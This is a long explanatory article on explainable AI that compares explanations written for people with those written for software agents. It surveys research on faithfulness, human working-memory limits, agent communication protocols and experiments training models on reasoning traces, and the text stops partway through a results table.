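# Explanations for machines and explanations for people: how they differ, and whether machine explanations can exceed human comprehension

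## What is an explanation, and who is it for?

An explanation is a message or structure that lets its recipient answer why or how questions about a system, a decision or a fact. The explainer, who produces it, and the recipient, who is meant to use it, can each be a person or a machine. In artificial intelligence, the explainer is usually a program and the recipient a person. For example, a bank's software might explain to an applicant why it turned down a loan. Explainable AI (XAI), the research field that deals with such cases, almost always assumes a human recipient. Since 2017, a much smaller body of work has considered explanations for software agents, which are programs that pursue tasks and exchange messages with other programs or with people. If programs can explain things to one another, people might not be able to follow some of their explanations.

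*Asking 'Why' in AI* (Preece, 2018) traces machine explanation to the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned with rules supplied by human specialists. One of these systems, the medical program MYCIN, had two commands for requesting explanations. When MYCIN gave a conclusion, the user could type HOW to see a list of the rules behind it, with numbers for the degree of certainty. When MYCIN asked for information, the user could type WHY to see the goal and sub-goals it was pursuing.

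Most current systems contain no such rules. A neural network is a large mathematical function built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a new number on. Training changes the weights until the outputs fit many examples. The numbers the units compute for a particular input are called activations. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, which lets it write text piece by piece. Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and this text is called the chain of thought, or reasoning trace. It reads like an explanation of the answer, but it may leave out or misstate what produced the answer. A list of the weights is no substitute, since, as Preece remarks, it is "unlikely to be informative to anyone".

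### What makes an explanation good

An explanation is faithful if it reports the actual causes of the behaviour it explains, whether or not it sounds plausible. Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, uses the example of an image classifier that reliably separates wolves from huskies in test pictures, but does so by the snow in the background. A faithful explanation would point to the snow, even though more people would be satisfied by a false one about the shape of the muzzle. Weller therefore advises against scoring explanations by what a person thinks is relevant in the picture. His own standard also requires that no important detail be hidden, and he admits that it is hard to state precisely. Faithfulness alone would let a company choose, from many faithful explanations, the one that suits it and give that to its customers.

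A recipient's acceptance of an explanation is poor evidence of any of this. Weller describes a 1978 experiment in which researchers tried to jump the queue for a busy library copier. They succeeded 60% of the time when they gave no reason and 94% of the time when they said they were in a rush. When they said "because I have to make copies", which told the listener nothing, they still succeeded 93% of the time.

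A better test is simulatability, which is how well the recipient can predict the system's outputs from the explanation alone. Someone who has read the faithful account of the wolf classifier should be able to predict its output for a husky standing in snow. A recipient who comprehends an explanation can also answer what-if questions and pass the explanation on. Weller suggests testing the last of these by having the recipient explain the system to a newcomer, then giving the newcomer any test of understanding. The idea is based on a saying attributed to the physicist Richard Feynman about explaining things to a six-year-old.

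Checking means establishing that an explanation is correct, and it can happen without comprehension. Anyone with a calculator can check that 8,051 is 83 times 97 without knowing how somebody found the two factors. Comprehension can also happen without checking. Anyone can comprehend the story about the wolf's muzzle, draw predictions from it and teach it to others without noticing that it is wrong. There is also some tension between comprehension and faithfulness, because a more faithful explanation may, as Weller notes, demand more time and effort than its audience has.

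### Must the recipient understand?

Researchers have never agreed on one definition of explanation. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) called the task of interpretation underspecified, and *Explainable AI (XAI)* (Saeed and Omlin, 2021) reviewed 58 papers, most of them surveys, and found no agreement on the basic terms. This does little harm for most purposes, but the choice of definition can decide whether a message that no person can follow counts as an explanation, before any evidence is considered.

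Omicini's *Not just for humans* (2020) defines explanation as an act of the explainer alone. The idea comes from the teaching of mathematics, where theorists separate acquiring a concept from acquiring a representation of it in signs. A teacher cannot hand over the concept of a straight line, but she can represent it with a sentence, a drawing or an equation, and switch to another when one fails. Omicini calls a change between systems of signs, such as from equation to drawing, a conversion, and a change within one system, such as from one equation of a curve to another, a treatment. On his account, explaining consists of making such changes. It "does neither require nor ensure per se any understanding" in the recipient, although an explainer who knows something about the recipient can aim for it. His example is textbook writers, who explain things to nobody in particular and assume only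 a general level of competence.

Other definitions include a recipient, usually a human. Saeed and Omlin quote an earlier survey that describes an explanation as an interface between humans and a decision-maker, both accurate and "comprehensible to humans". Omicini finds the recipient included in discussions of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection regulation, where the citizen's "right to explanation" covers both making something understandable and understanding it. *Explanation for Humans, for Machines, for Human-Machine Interactions?* (Chaput, Cordier and Mille, 2021) gives the user a more active role, defining an explanation as a process that users help to construct while doing their own tasks and using their own knowledge. The paper blames the lack of such a process for MYCIN's failure with physicians, who did not dispute the quality of its diagnoses but could not add their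 own knowledge to the system.

Suppose one program sends another a long derivation that no human can follow, and the second program uses it successfully. If explanations must be comprehensible to humans, the derivation is not an explanation, and machine explanations by definition cannot exceed human comprehension. Chaput and colleagues would also have to reject it, because no user took part in making it. Omicini's definition would include it, but would also include a derivation that no person or program could ever use. Because Omicini requires the explainer to produce a symbolic representation, the definition also seems to exclude a raw block of activations copied from one network into another, however much the second network gained from it.

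Defining an explanation relative to its recipient, whatever that recipient is, avoids these results. Some existing wordings are general enough to allow this. The Alignment Forum's glossary entry *Transparency/Interpretability* refers to AI systems being understood "by humans or other outside observers". Saeed and Omlin's definition refers to insights for a "targeted audience" with a need, although every audience they list is human.

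Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *TIP*, turned the idea into mathematics. Their recipient is a "target model" $M_T$, which "may or may not be a human", with an expected error $e_{M_T}$ on some task. A procedure conveys information to it, and it becomes $M_T'$. The procedure is $\delta$-interpretable if

$$e_{M_T'} \leq \delta \cdot e_{M_T}.$$

If the recipient's error falls from 20% to 15%, $\delta$ is 0.75. Values nearer to zero are better, and a value above 1 means the recipient's error rose. The recipient has to remain the same kind of model before and after, which limits the information it can use. In one example, the recipient is a linear model that predicts patients' medical costs from 32 groups of diagnoses, and the source is a more complex model that uses 264. The linear model can't use information about how two diagnoses interact, because it can only add up separate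 contributions. In another example, the recipient is a semiconductor engineer who improved his manufacturing process after studying a list of rules.

*A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures* (2017), another statement of the same definition, adds that the target model need not be interpretable. Explainer and recipient could then both be opaque to people, and we could still measure the quality of the transfer between them. However, the formula measures how much the procedure helps the target model, and a procedure can help without explaining. Dhurandhar and colleagues even allow the procedure to be an oracle that only produces useful information. A program that learns from an oracle's better labels will make fewer errors, but it may be no better at answering why questions.

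### Where the question comes from

The suggestion that such explanations might exceed human comprehension goes back to a short passage in Weller's 2017 paper for a workshop on human interpretability. Most of the paper concerns transparency towards people and the harm it can do, but its seventh section discusses "machine interpretability", meaning help for machines to understand. This includes helping machines understand each other as well as humans, so that a self-driving car at a crossroads, for example, responds properly when another driver beckons it forward. Weller hoped for agents that form flexible, general concepts and communicate them efficiently. He wrote that it would be highly desirable for people to understand these concepts too, but that it might be easier to begin with communication between machines, and that complex structures might develop that are "beyond easy human understanding".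 He also proposed measuring an explanation by how much the receiving agent's performance improves.

Preece discussed machine-to-machine explanation in the closing paragraph of his 2018 article. He was concerned with the Internet of Things (networks of connected devices), especially where safety is at stake. He cited Dhurandhar and colleagues as starting to study how explanations for machines differ from those for people, and he expected future AI systems to need both kinds. He did not claim that either kind would exceed human comprehension.

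Saeed and Omlin brought these strands together in 2021, though only three of their 58 papers, including Preece's and Weller's, appear under the heading of machine-to-machine explanation. They credit Preece with the forecast that systems will provide both kinds of explanation, and cite Weller for the claim that "complex structures that are beyond the comprehension of humans may be developed". Weller's phrase was "beyond easy human understanding". It appears both in his workshop paper and in the extended text they cite, a 2019 book chapter titled *Transparency: Motivations and Challenges*, which is still referred to as Weller (2017) after the date of its first posting. Saeed and Omlin dropped the word "easy" themselves, probably without meaning anything by it.

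The difference is still considerable. Many things are beyond easy understanding, including most of graduate mathematics, but people understand them with effort. Weller also offered the remark as a possibility, in one sentence, with no experiment or argument to support it. Saeed and Omlin make a stronger claim with no additional support.

### What "machine explanation" can mean

Neither Weller nor Saeed and Omlin say what the complex structures would be. Later work provides at least three candidates, which have quite different implications for a human reader.

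One kind of explanation for machines is text that one agent writes for another. Omicini imagines a legal support system in which some agents are neural networks trained on past cases and others reason by logic from a formal version of the law. The agents would have to explain themselves to each other to agree on a proposal before presenting it to human decision-makers. Messages between agents built on language models are also of this kind, and so is a chain of thought when another program reads it. People can usually read such text, but they cannot tell just by reading it whether it is faithful or whether its words carry their ordinary meaning.

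Models can also use latent communication, in which one model passes activations or similar numbers to another without first turning them into words. Dhurandhar and colleagues test a related but much simpler idea, using a complex model's confidence scores to train a simpler one. A label gives only the likelier answer for an example, while a confidence score also gives how likely that answer is. A person can easily read a single probability but can't understand thousands of activations until somebody finds a way to translate them, and the translation then needs checking too.

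Lastly, a formal certificate is a record, such as a proof file, that a simple program can check step by step. Each step follows a stated rule, so a person can verify any one of them, and the checking program may be short enough to inspect in full. People can therefore be sure that a result is correct without understanding why it holds. The certificate may do little to help even the checking program understand the result, since that program only applies rules one at a time.

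### Beyond comprehension in practice and in principle

An explanation is beyond comprehension in practice when it is too long or intricate for people to follow with the time and memory they have. There were early signs of this in MYCIN. Preece reports that its rule traces became harder to follow as the chains of rules grew longer, and that they generally stayed short only because the program had few possibilities to search. HOW was of limited use to MYCIN's developers for finding faults, because the difficult faults came from complex and unexpected interactions between rules, even though a specialist could easily understand each rule on its own.

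Better notation, a good summary, more training or a larger team may overcome limits of this kind. The limits also differ from person to person. The part of MYCIN that drew up lists of recommended drugs was ordinary program code, which a programmer could understand but the physicians who used the system could not.

An explanation is beyond comprehension in principle only if no human mind could grasp it with any aid. It isn't enough that the explanation is very long, or that everyone who has tried to understand it so far has failed. The claim needs an argument about what human minds can and cannot do. That argument has to specify which aids count, since a person with a computer can follow things that a person with pencil and paper cannot. Weller's sentence includes the word "easy", so it commits him only to a limit in practice. Saeed and Omlin's sentence could mean a limit in practice or in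 principle.

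## How do explanations for people and for software agents differ?

Consider an invented example. A lender's computer model gives a loan applicant a score of 570. The lender requires 600, so it turns her down. The model uses 12 features of the applicant, starting from a base value of 620 and adding or subtracting points for each feature:

| Feature | Points | Feature | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | −45 | Existing loans | −16 |
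| Card balance relative to limit | −22 | Savings | +11 |
| Income | +18 | Size of the loan | −8 |
| Years in current job | +9 | Number of open accounts | +3 |
| Recent credit applications | −12 | Years at current address | +4 |
| Age of oldest account | +14 | Length of the loan | −6 |

In a short letter, the lender tells the applicant her score and the threshold. The lender adds that missed payments lowered her score by 45 points and that she would have scored 615 without them. A loan broker's software agent receives the base value, all 12 contributions, the threshold and the model's version number.

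The applicant now knows why the lender refused her instead of accepting her, which is probably what she wanted. She can't tell whether paying off her credit card would have been enough, but the agent can. Without the 22 points lost to the card balance, the score would be 592, which is still too low. Without the 12 points lost to recent credit applications as well, it would be 604, so there was another way to reach the threshold that the letter didn't mention. The agent can also check the addition, apply a different threshold, or combine this record with thousands of others to find out which features most often lead to refusals. The version number lets it avoid comparing scores that came from different models.

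The agent can read in the message that the applicant's present income added 18 points, but it would have to run the model to find out how many points a higher income would add. Neither recipient can tell from the message alone whether the model really computed the score this way, or whether 45 points is a fair penalty.

The two messages differ in several ways. The right-hand column below describes a conventional program, but the description fits agents built on language models less well.

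| | For a person | For a software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Why this outcome and not the one I expected? | Whatever the task requires, including questions that come up later |
| Selection | One or two causes | Every value that went into the result |
| Size | A few items at a time | As much as storage and computing time allow |
| Vocabulary | Words the person already knows | Any term that both programs define in the same way |
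| Assumed knowledge | Common sense, which fills the gaps | Only the agreed format and definitions |
| Precision | Round numbers and ordinary words | Exact values, units and versions |
| Dialogue | Follow-up questions | Fixed types of reply, such as "refute" or "revise" |
| Success | The person understands, accepts or decides better | The agent reproduces the result or performs its task better |

### What people ask for

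The best evidence about explanations for people comes from research on how people explain things to one another. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on the subject from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. One of his main findings is that explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why an event happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of some other event, which Miller calls the foil. People often leave the foil unspoken. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave it closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning.

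A foil makes an explanation shorter. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods by their legs, eyes, wings and stingers. A full explanation of why it labels a picture as a beetle has to mention all four features. If the foil is "spider", the explanation only has to mention that the animal has six legs.

In the loan example the foil is approval, but the lender still has to choose which causes to cite, because the card balance and the recent applications together would also account for the difference. People make such choices all the time. Miller describes a story about a fatal car accident that contains over 20 events and 30 causes in a few paragraphs. People who explain the accident mention only a few of them and tend to prefer unusual or intentional causes. Similarly, people say the space shuttle Challenger exploded because of faulty seals and don't mention the oxygen in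 the atmosphere, although the explosion needed both.

This preference for few causes can lead people to favor a simple explanation even when a more complex one is more likely to be true. In an experiment by Lombrozo that Miller reviews, participants chose whether to explain a patient's symptoms by one disease or by several separate ones. Without information about how common the diseases were, they chose the single disease. When they had that information, they chose the combination only if it was a good deal more likely.

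Explanations between people also depend on what the listener already knows. Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight. Each participant then explained the assault to a partner. If the partner seemed to know about George's character, participants talked about the circumstances of the fight, and vice versa. Miller connects this to the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of cooperative conversation, which include giving as much information as the listener needs and no more.

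Unneeded information can mislead people. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Adding irrelevant details about him raised the predictions for the 3-hour student and lowered them for the 31-hour student. The effect disappeared in a follow-up study where the researchers told participants that the details were picked at random. People apparently assume that a speaker has a reason for including something. For the same reason, an applicant who received all 12 contributions might give too little weight to her missed payments.

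People sometimes do better with more information. Kulesza and colleagues varied how correct and how complete the explanations for song recommendations were. Explanations that were both correct and complete gave people the most accurate picture of how the recommender worked, though they required more effort. Miller's review concentrates on everyday explanations of single events, whereas an engineer looking for a fault in the lender's model would want the 12 numbers.

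Miller would not call those numbers an explanation when the lender gives them to an ordinary applicant. He calls extracting and displaying a chain of causes causal attribution, and he thinks explaining begins only when someone selects from the chain what the listener needs. This rule is reasonable for people, but for software agents it would exclude the most useful message the broker's agent could get.

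### How much people can hold in mind

People select what to include in an explanation partly because they can hold only a few items in mind at once. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested a limit of about seven items. Nelson Cowan later put it at about four chunks, meaning groups of items that belong together. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example of 911 007 101 123, which has twelve digits but only four chunks. It also reports that capacity depends on the material, from about eight digits down to one or two shaded cubes. According to *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, Chen and Cowan found that people recalled about three chunks, whatever their size, when prevented from silently repeating the list. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* points out that psychologists still disagree about how to define and measure the limited resource behind these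 figures.

These experiments concern lists, but understanding an explanation takes more than remembering a list because its parts affect one another. *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), by Halford, Baker, McCredden and Bain, directly tested how well people handle such dependencies by asking participants to interpret graphs of statistical interactions. In a two-way interaction, the effect of one variable depends on another. For example, a discount might raise sales more in winter than in summer. In a three-way interaction, that dependence varies with a third variable, so the seasonal difference in the discount's effect might be larger in cities than in villages. The researchers chose such problems because people can't easily break them into smaller parts and have to consider all the variables together.

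Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and they did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. The researchers concluded that a structure of four variables is at the limit of what people can process. Confidence fell along with performance, according to a news release from the University of Queensland (2005). Lack of training doesn't seem to be the reason, since the participants were academics used to interpreting this type of data, according to a summary quoted in a blog post, *You can handle four variables at a time* (2005). The limit applies to what a person can consider in a single step, though, and people solve much larger problems by taking many steps.

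Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, studied explanations more like those a computer system would produce. Participants read short lists of if-then rules, which the researchers had written by hand but presented as the output of a machine learning system. The rules matched meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to predict a recommendation, verify one, or decide whether one would still be right if an observation changed. The researchers varied the length of the explanation, the number of newly defined concepts, and how often the same conditions recurred.

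New concepts affected performance more than repeated conditions did, for both meals and medicines and across all three tasks. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier version of the study, reports that people answered more slowly when a recurring combination of conditions had a name than when the rules spelled it out each time. The researchers had expected names to save readers time. With explanations this small, added complexity mostly slowed people down and had much less effect on their accuracy.

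This seems to conflict with research on chunks, which finds that grouping items makes them easier to remember. But a chunk probably has to be familiar before it helps. Chen and Cowan's participants could treat a pair of words as one item once they had learned it well, while the readers of the alien rules had only just met each new concept. A mortgage adviser can use "credit utilisation" in place of a whole phrase, but most applicants would have to learn the term first. A conventional program can replace a defined name with its definition with very little computation, so explanations between programs can introduce as many new terms as needed.

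In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) also treat understanding as dependent on the recipient's background knowledge. They distinguish functional understanding, which is enough to use something, from structural understanding, which covers how and why it works. Someone who knows that flipping a switch turns on the light has a functional understanding of the circuit. The applicant gets a similar understanding from the loan letter. She learns how missed payments affected her score, which may be all she needs to know before she applies again.

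### What software agents need

In *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) suggest starting from what the recipient, human or artificial, will do with the explanation. Their main example is a telephone network in which delays must never exceed 25 milliseconds. One agent predicts that delays will soon be too long, and another looks for the cause, such as a congested router port. A third, a constraint solver, searches for a different network configuration that meets all the requirements, and a planner works out how to carry out the change.

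Each agent can explain its result in a different form. The predictor can list the measurements that contributed most to its forecast, and the agent that found the cause can give the facts and rules that establish it. If no configuration meets all the requirements, the constraint solver can identify a set of requirements that conflict and suggest which one to relax. Čyras and colleagues mainly intend these explanations for human operators. Other agents could use them too, but would need them in exact form. "The network is busy" might satisfy a customer, but a constraint solver would need data on which port is congested and by how much.

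The contents of an explanation for an agent depend on whether the agent will recompute the result, combine it with others or contest it. To recompute a loan score, the broker's agent needs the inputs, the rule for combining them and the model version. To combine the score with another lender's, it needs the scale of each, because 570 may be a good score elsewhere. To contest the score, it needs the separate steps so that it can object to a specific one, such as the lender counting an on-time payment as missed.

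An explanation that suits the explainer may still fail the recipient. Ciatto, Schumacher and colleagues, in *Agent-Based Explanations in AI*, write $I_A(X)$ for how easily an agent $A$, human or software, can interpret an object $X$. Explaining $X$ means producing another object $X'$ for which

$$I_A(X') > I_A(X)$$

for some agent $A$. The same $X'$ may be no easier than $X$ for a different agent $B$. A table of 12 contributions is an improvement on the model's program code for the broker's agent, and perhaps not for the applicant. Ciatto and colleagues leave $I_A$ unmeasured, since nobody can look into the minds of most agents, and they expect explainer and recipient to sort out mismatches by communicating.

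Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*, designed a protocol for agents to exchange predictions and explanations. The agents can be people or programs. Each message contains a case, a prediction and an explanation. The recipient compares the prediction and explanation with its own for the same case, then replies with one of four labels (ratify, refute, revise or reject) or ends the session. In one example, a system that reads chest X-rays classified a patient as not having Covid and gave five reasons, including a low probability of clouding in the lungs. A senior radiologist objected that the explanation left out a clouded area in the upper right lung that was consistent with Covid.

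Baskar and colleagues count this objection as evidence that the radiologist found the explanation intelligible, because the radiologist could say what was wrong with it. They also accept ratification and improved performance as evidence. None of these is conclusive, since a recipient can ratify an explanation without understanding it or refute one it has misread. But all three can be observed in programs as well as in people, unlike a feeling of having understood. Human explainers sometimes have aims other than being understood. Miller remarks that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better if the purpose is to win people's trust or get them to act in some positive way.

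The protocol works only if the two agents share a standard for when predictions match and when explanations agree. A program can test agreement by a fixed procedure if the explanations are in formal logic, but Baskar and colleagues expect that comparing explanations in ordinary language may require a model trained on data. Two people can usually settle whether their explanations agree by talking, though they can also fail to notice that they mean different things.

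### How agents exchange reasons

Software agents had standard languages long before language models. Omicini describes the agent communication languages that the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents standardised in 2002. These languages follow speech act theory, which treats an utterance as an action such as informing or requesting. Agents using one share a grammar and an ontology (an agreed set of terms and the relations between them), so programs with very different designs can exchange messages.

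Agents can share a language without giving reasons for what they say. Some versions of such a language assume that agents state only what they believe, which Omicini considers impractical in open systems where anyone can add an agent. He also thinks trust and reputation work poorly when agents keep joining and leaving. Later techniques let agents support their statements with arguments, but in his view these still don't address the general problem of how agents can understand one another's reasoning.

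Omicini therefore proposes "explanation-ready agents". Each agent would have its own explanation module, which represents the agent's reasoning and results in symbols and can restate them in other forms. A neural network would need such a module as much as a program that reasons by logic. He would judge an agent's expressive power by how many forms of representation it can handle and how well it can switch between them. The proposal is a design sketch, with no working system. The hardest part is the neural network's module, which would have to give a symbolic account of a process that doesn't use such symbols. Omicini doesn't explain how anyone could confirm that the account is faithful.

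The problem is easier for programs that do reason in explicit steps. Researchers designed the Proof Markup Language in the 2000s so that such programs could send each other a conclusion together with the premises, rules and sources behind it. Agents built on language models now connect through other protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, links models to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), from 2025, lets agents pass tasks to one another. Both can carry text and structured data, so a sender can include its reasons, but as first released, neither protocol required reasons or had a dedicated field for them.

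### When the features interact

In the loan model each feature adds or subtracts points regardless of the others. Real models often contain interactions. Missed payments might cost more when the applicant's card balance is also high, and this extra cost might depend on her income. If $b$ is the base value and each $c$ is a contribution in points, a score with interactions among up to four features is

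$$s = b + \sum_i c_i + \sum_{i<j} c_{ij} + \sum_{i<j<k} c_{ijk} + \sum_{i<j<k<l} c_{ijkl}.$$

Twelve features form 66 pairs, 220 triples and 495 groups of four. With the 12 separate contributions, this makes 793 numbers. The broker's agent can add up all 793 as reliably as it added up 12, and in negligible time.

The lender could still send the applicant a short, correct letter by running the model again with no missed payments and reporting the new score, which might again be 615. But she would now learn less from it. Missed payments enter into 232 of the 793 numbers, so the loss of 45 points applies only to someone with the same card balance, income and so on. Her neighbour might lose 10 points for the same missed payments, or 80. She also can't add the 45 points to the effect of another improvement and expect the total to be right.

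Sending her all 793 numbers would not solve this. The quantity is manageable if only a few of the numbers are large, because the lender can list those and ignore the rest. The interactions are harder to deal with. A single contribution from a group of four features is already at the limit Halford's team found. Groups of five would add 792 more numbers, each describing a relationship of the kind on which the team's participants performed at chance.

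She could make progress by holding some features fixed. For example, she could study how missed payments and card balance work together for applicants with her income and job. This would give her a correct picture of one part of the model, and with enough time she could study other parts. But to fit the parts together, she would again have to consider many features at once. So in practice she couldn't comprehend the full explanation, even though she could understand any small part of it and check any sum with a calculator.

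### Language models as recipients

The contrast is weaker for the many software agents now built on language models. These models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so they can use ordinary words and supply much of the background that a human listener would. But a language model can process only a certain amount of text at once, longer inputs cost more, and the model may fail to use a detail in the middle of a long document. A short explanation that picks out the relevant cause could therefore suit a language model for some of the same reasons that it suits a person. Researchers have to test separately whether irrelevant details also dilute a model's predictions, as they did with the student's grades.

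People can also use detailed explanations, and some programs don't need them. A person with a spreadsheet can do everything that the broker's agent did with the 12 contributions, and an auditor would insist on having them. A program that only sorts applications into accepted and refused needs just the score. Much of the apparent difference between people and machines comes from differences in purpose and tools. Čyras and colleagues similarly treat the purpose of an explanation as more important than whether its recipient is human.

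An agent built on a language model still differs from a person in how it can use other programs. It can read a two-sentence summary and pass the 793 numbers to an ordinary program, which adds them up exactly and returns the answer within the same task. A person can use the same program, but she has to read its answers one at a time, and the program doesn't increase how much she can relate in a single step.

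In the 1980s the computer scientist Donald Michie used the term "human window" for the range of representations that people can comprehend, given the brain's limits on memory and computation. Baskar and colleagues note that, by symmetry, there should also be a "machine window", which Michie did not consider. For a constraint solver, this window would include long lists of exact conditions and exclude almost everything in the loan letter. For a language model, it would include the letter and probably much of what people write for each other. Finding out how closely it matches the human window would require experiments that give the same explanations to people and models.

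## Do the explanations that help machines also make sense to people?

An experiment that compares people and models as readers needs a score that applies to both. Weller's proposal to judge an explanation by how much the recipient's performance improves can supply one. He put it in words, but for a message of limited size from agent A to agent B, it can be written as

$$G(m) = P_B(m) - P_B(\varnothing), \qquad |m| \leq k.$$

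Here $P_B(m)$ is B's performance after receiving the message $m$, $P_B(\varnothing)$ is its performance with no message, and $k$ is the maximum message length. Without a limit, A could send B a complete copy of itself, and B would do as well as A even though A had explained nothing. The limit is also the main way this measure differs from the error ratio that Dhurandhar and colleagues proposed in the same year. Weller didn't say how strict the limit should be, but he thought a fairly strict one might push agents to develop general concepts.

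The same score can be applied to people. Weller gives the example of advising a chess beginner to "try to control the center". If the beginner plays better afterwards, the advice was good, and there is no need to measure what the beginner now understands. A strong player would gain nothing from the same advice, so the score depends on what the recipient already knows.

Weller counted it as an advantage that the measure bypasses internal understanding, but the measure also doesn't test whether an explanation is faithful. In the loan example, falsely telling the broker's agent that the lender refuses everyone who has missed a payment might still help it predict refusals better than no message would. A high score also doesn't show that the content of the message produced the gain, which matters a great deal in the experiments on reasoning traces.

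### Tests with student models

Researchers have used a related measure for some years. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), Pruthi and colleagues call the model that needs explaining the teacher and train a second model, the student, to predict the teacher's outputs. One version of the student learns from examples of the teacher's inputs and outputs. Another version also gets explanations of those outputs. If $A$ is the rate at which student and teacher agree on new cases, the benefit of the explanations is

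$$A(S_{\text{with}}, T) - A(S_{\text{without}}, T).$$

The student gets explanations only during training, because an explanation of a test case could give away the answer. The benefit also depends on the student and the number of examples, so Pruthi and colleagues tried several kinds of student and several training set sizes.

Explanations in these tests don't have to be text. In *Learning to Scaffold* (2022), the student has to explain its own predictions, and training penalises it when its explanations differ from the teacher's. The researchers also adjusted the explainer so that its explanations would teach the student better.

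An explanation that teaches a student model well may still be of little use to a person. Pruthi and colleagues also ran a study with human participants, and *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) reports that its results differed significantly from those with student models. Pruthi and colleagues never meant the student test to imitate a human study, but the difference means that we can't infer an explanation's value for people from its value for a student model.

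Two automated tests can also give conflicting results. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares a student test with a judge-based test on question-answering models. For explanations that use a fixed template to state which parts of the input mattered, the two tests' scores correlated only weakly or even negatively.

### Reasoning traces that train models well

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, tested the same kinds of explanation, in the form of reasoning traces, on models and people. They trained small language models on the traces and asked human participants to rate the traces.

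The task was CoTemp QA, a collection of questions about things that happened at the same time. Each question comes with a list of dated facts about one person. One list has ten facts about Morus Hasratyan, including that he worked for Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966 and for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. The question is who else employed him while he was at the university, and the answer is the museum.

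The researchers prepared four kinds of trace, starting from a training set of 3,798 questions:

- **R1 traces** are what DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote before answering. The researchers kept only those that led to a correct answer.
- **Summaries** are versions of the R1 traces in under 100 words, written by OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini.
- **Explanations** are accounts of the reasoning that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards, with the question, the R1 trace and the answer in front of it.
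- **Correct traces** come from an ordinary program that fills in a template. They name the relation in time, such as "during", and quote the fact or facts that settle the question.

For one of the questions shown to participants, the R1 trace has over 300 words and the correct trace has about 40. The R1 trace goes through the person's jobs and their dates, and comments on whether the question has one answer or two and whether some of the facts are mistakes.

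Bhambri and colleagues trained four models to write one kind of trace and then an answer. The models were Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, where the number before the B is the approximate number of weights in billions. R1 traces gave the highest accuracy on new questions for every model except Qwen3-8B. Correct traces did worse than the summaries and explanations.

For the human half of the study, the researchers recruited 25 people for each kind of trace through the online platform Prolific. Each participant saw five questions, each with its answer and trace, and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with six statements about each trace. At the end, they answered three questions about their workload on a similar scale.

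| | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could anticipate the next steps | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
| I understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| It helped me understand why the model answered as it did | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
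| It was consistent with the facts | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Effort (lower is better) | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

People rated R1 traces worst on every measure. They rated correct traces best on all six statements, though they reported more effort with them than with summaries or explanations. So R1 traces, which were best for training most of the models, were the hardest for people to follow. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should produce separate explanations for users instead of expecting one text to serve both purposes.

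The evidence for this is suggestive but limited, because it comes from one fairly easy task and from models with at most eight billion weights. Length could also explain both results. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it writes, so a model that has learned to write long traces does more computation before it answers, while people tire of reading them. R1 traces also contain more of the work, since they compare dates that the template leaves out. An experiment that varied only clarity and kept length fixed would help separate these possibilities.

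The study's numbers also have problems. Bhambri and colleagues give the number of participants as 100 in some places and 125 in another. They call the figures in the table medians, but each participant answered the workload questions once, in whole numbers, and the median of 25 whole numbers can't be 4.65, so the figures are probably averages. Their significance tests found no reliable difference in mental demand between R1 traces and either summaries or explanations, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of well over a point and a half on a five-point scale. The differences between R1 traces and correct traces were significant on every measure.

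The study had participants rate the traces but did not test whether they could predict the model's answers to other questions, so it measured how well people felt they understood rather than simulatability. The last two statements about the traces, on gaps and consistency, are labelled "faithfulness", but participants could not tell whether a trace reported the actual causes of an answer, so a neat template unrelated to how the model reached its answer could have scored just as well.

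### Training on wrong or irrelevant traces

In a companion paper, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), the same researchers looked more closely at what models gain from traces by comparing training with no traces, with correct traces and with deliberately incorrect ones. The incorrect traces used the same template but named the wrong relation and quoted the wrong fact, though the right answer still came after them. Besides CoTemp QA, the researchers used MARCO, which contains real search queries with passages from web pages, and bAbI, a set of simple reading-comprehension exercises. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

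| Task and model | No traces | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
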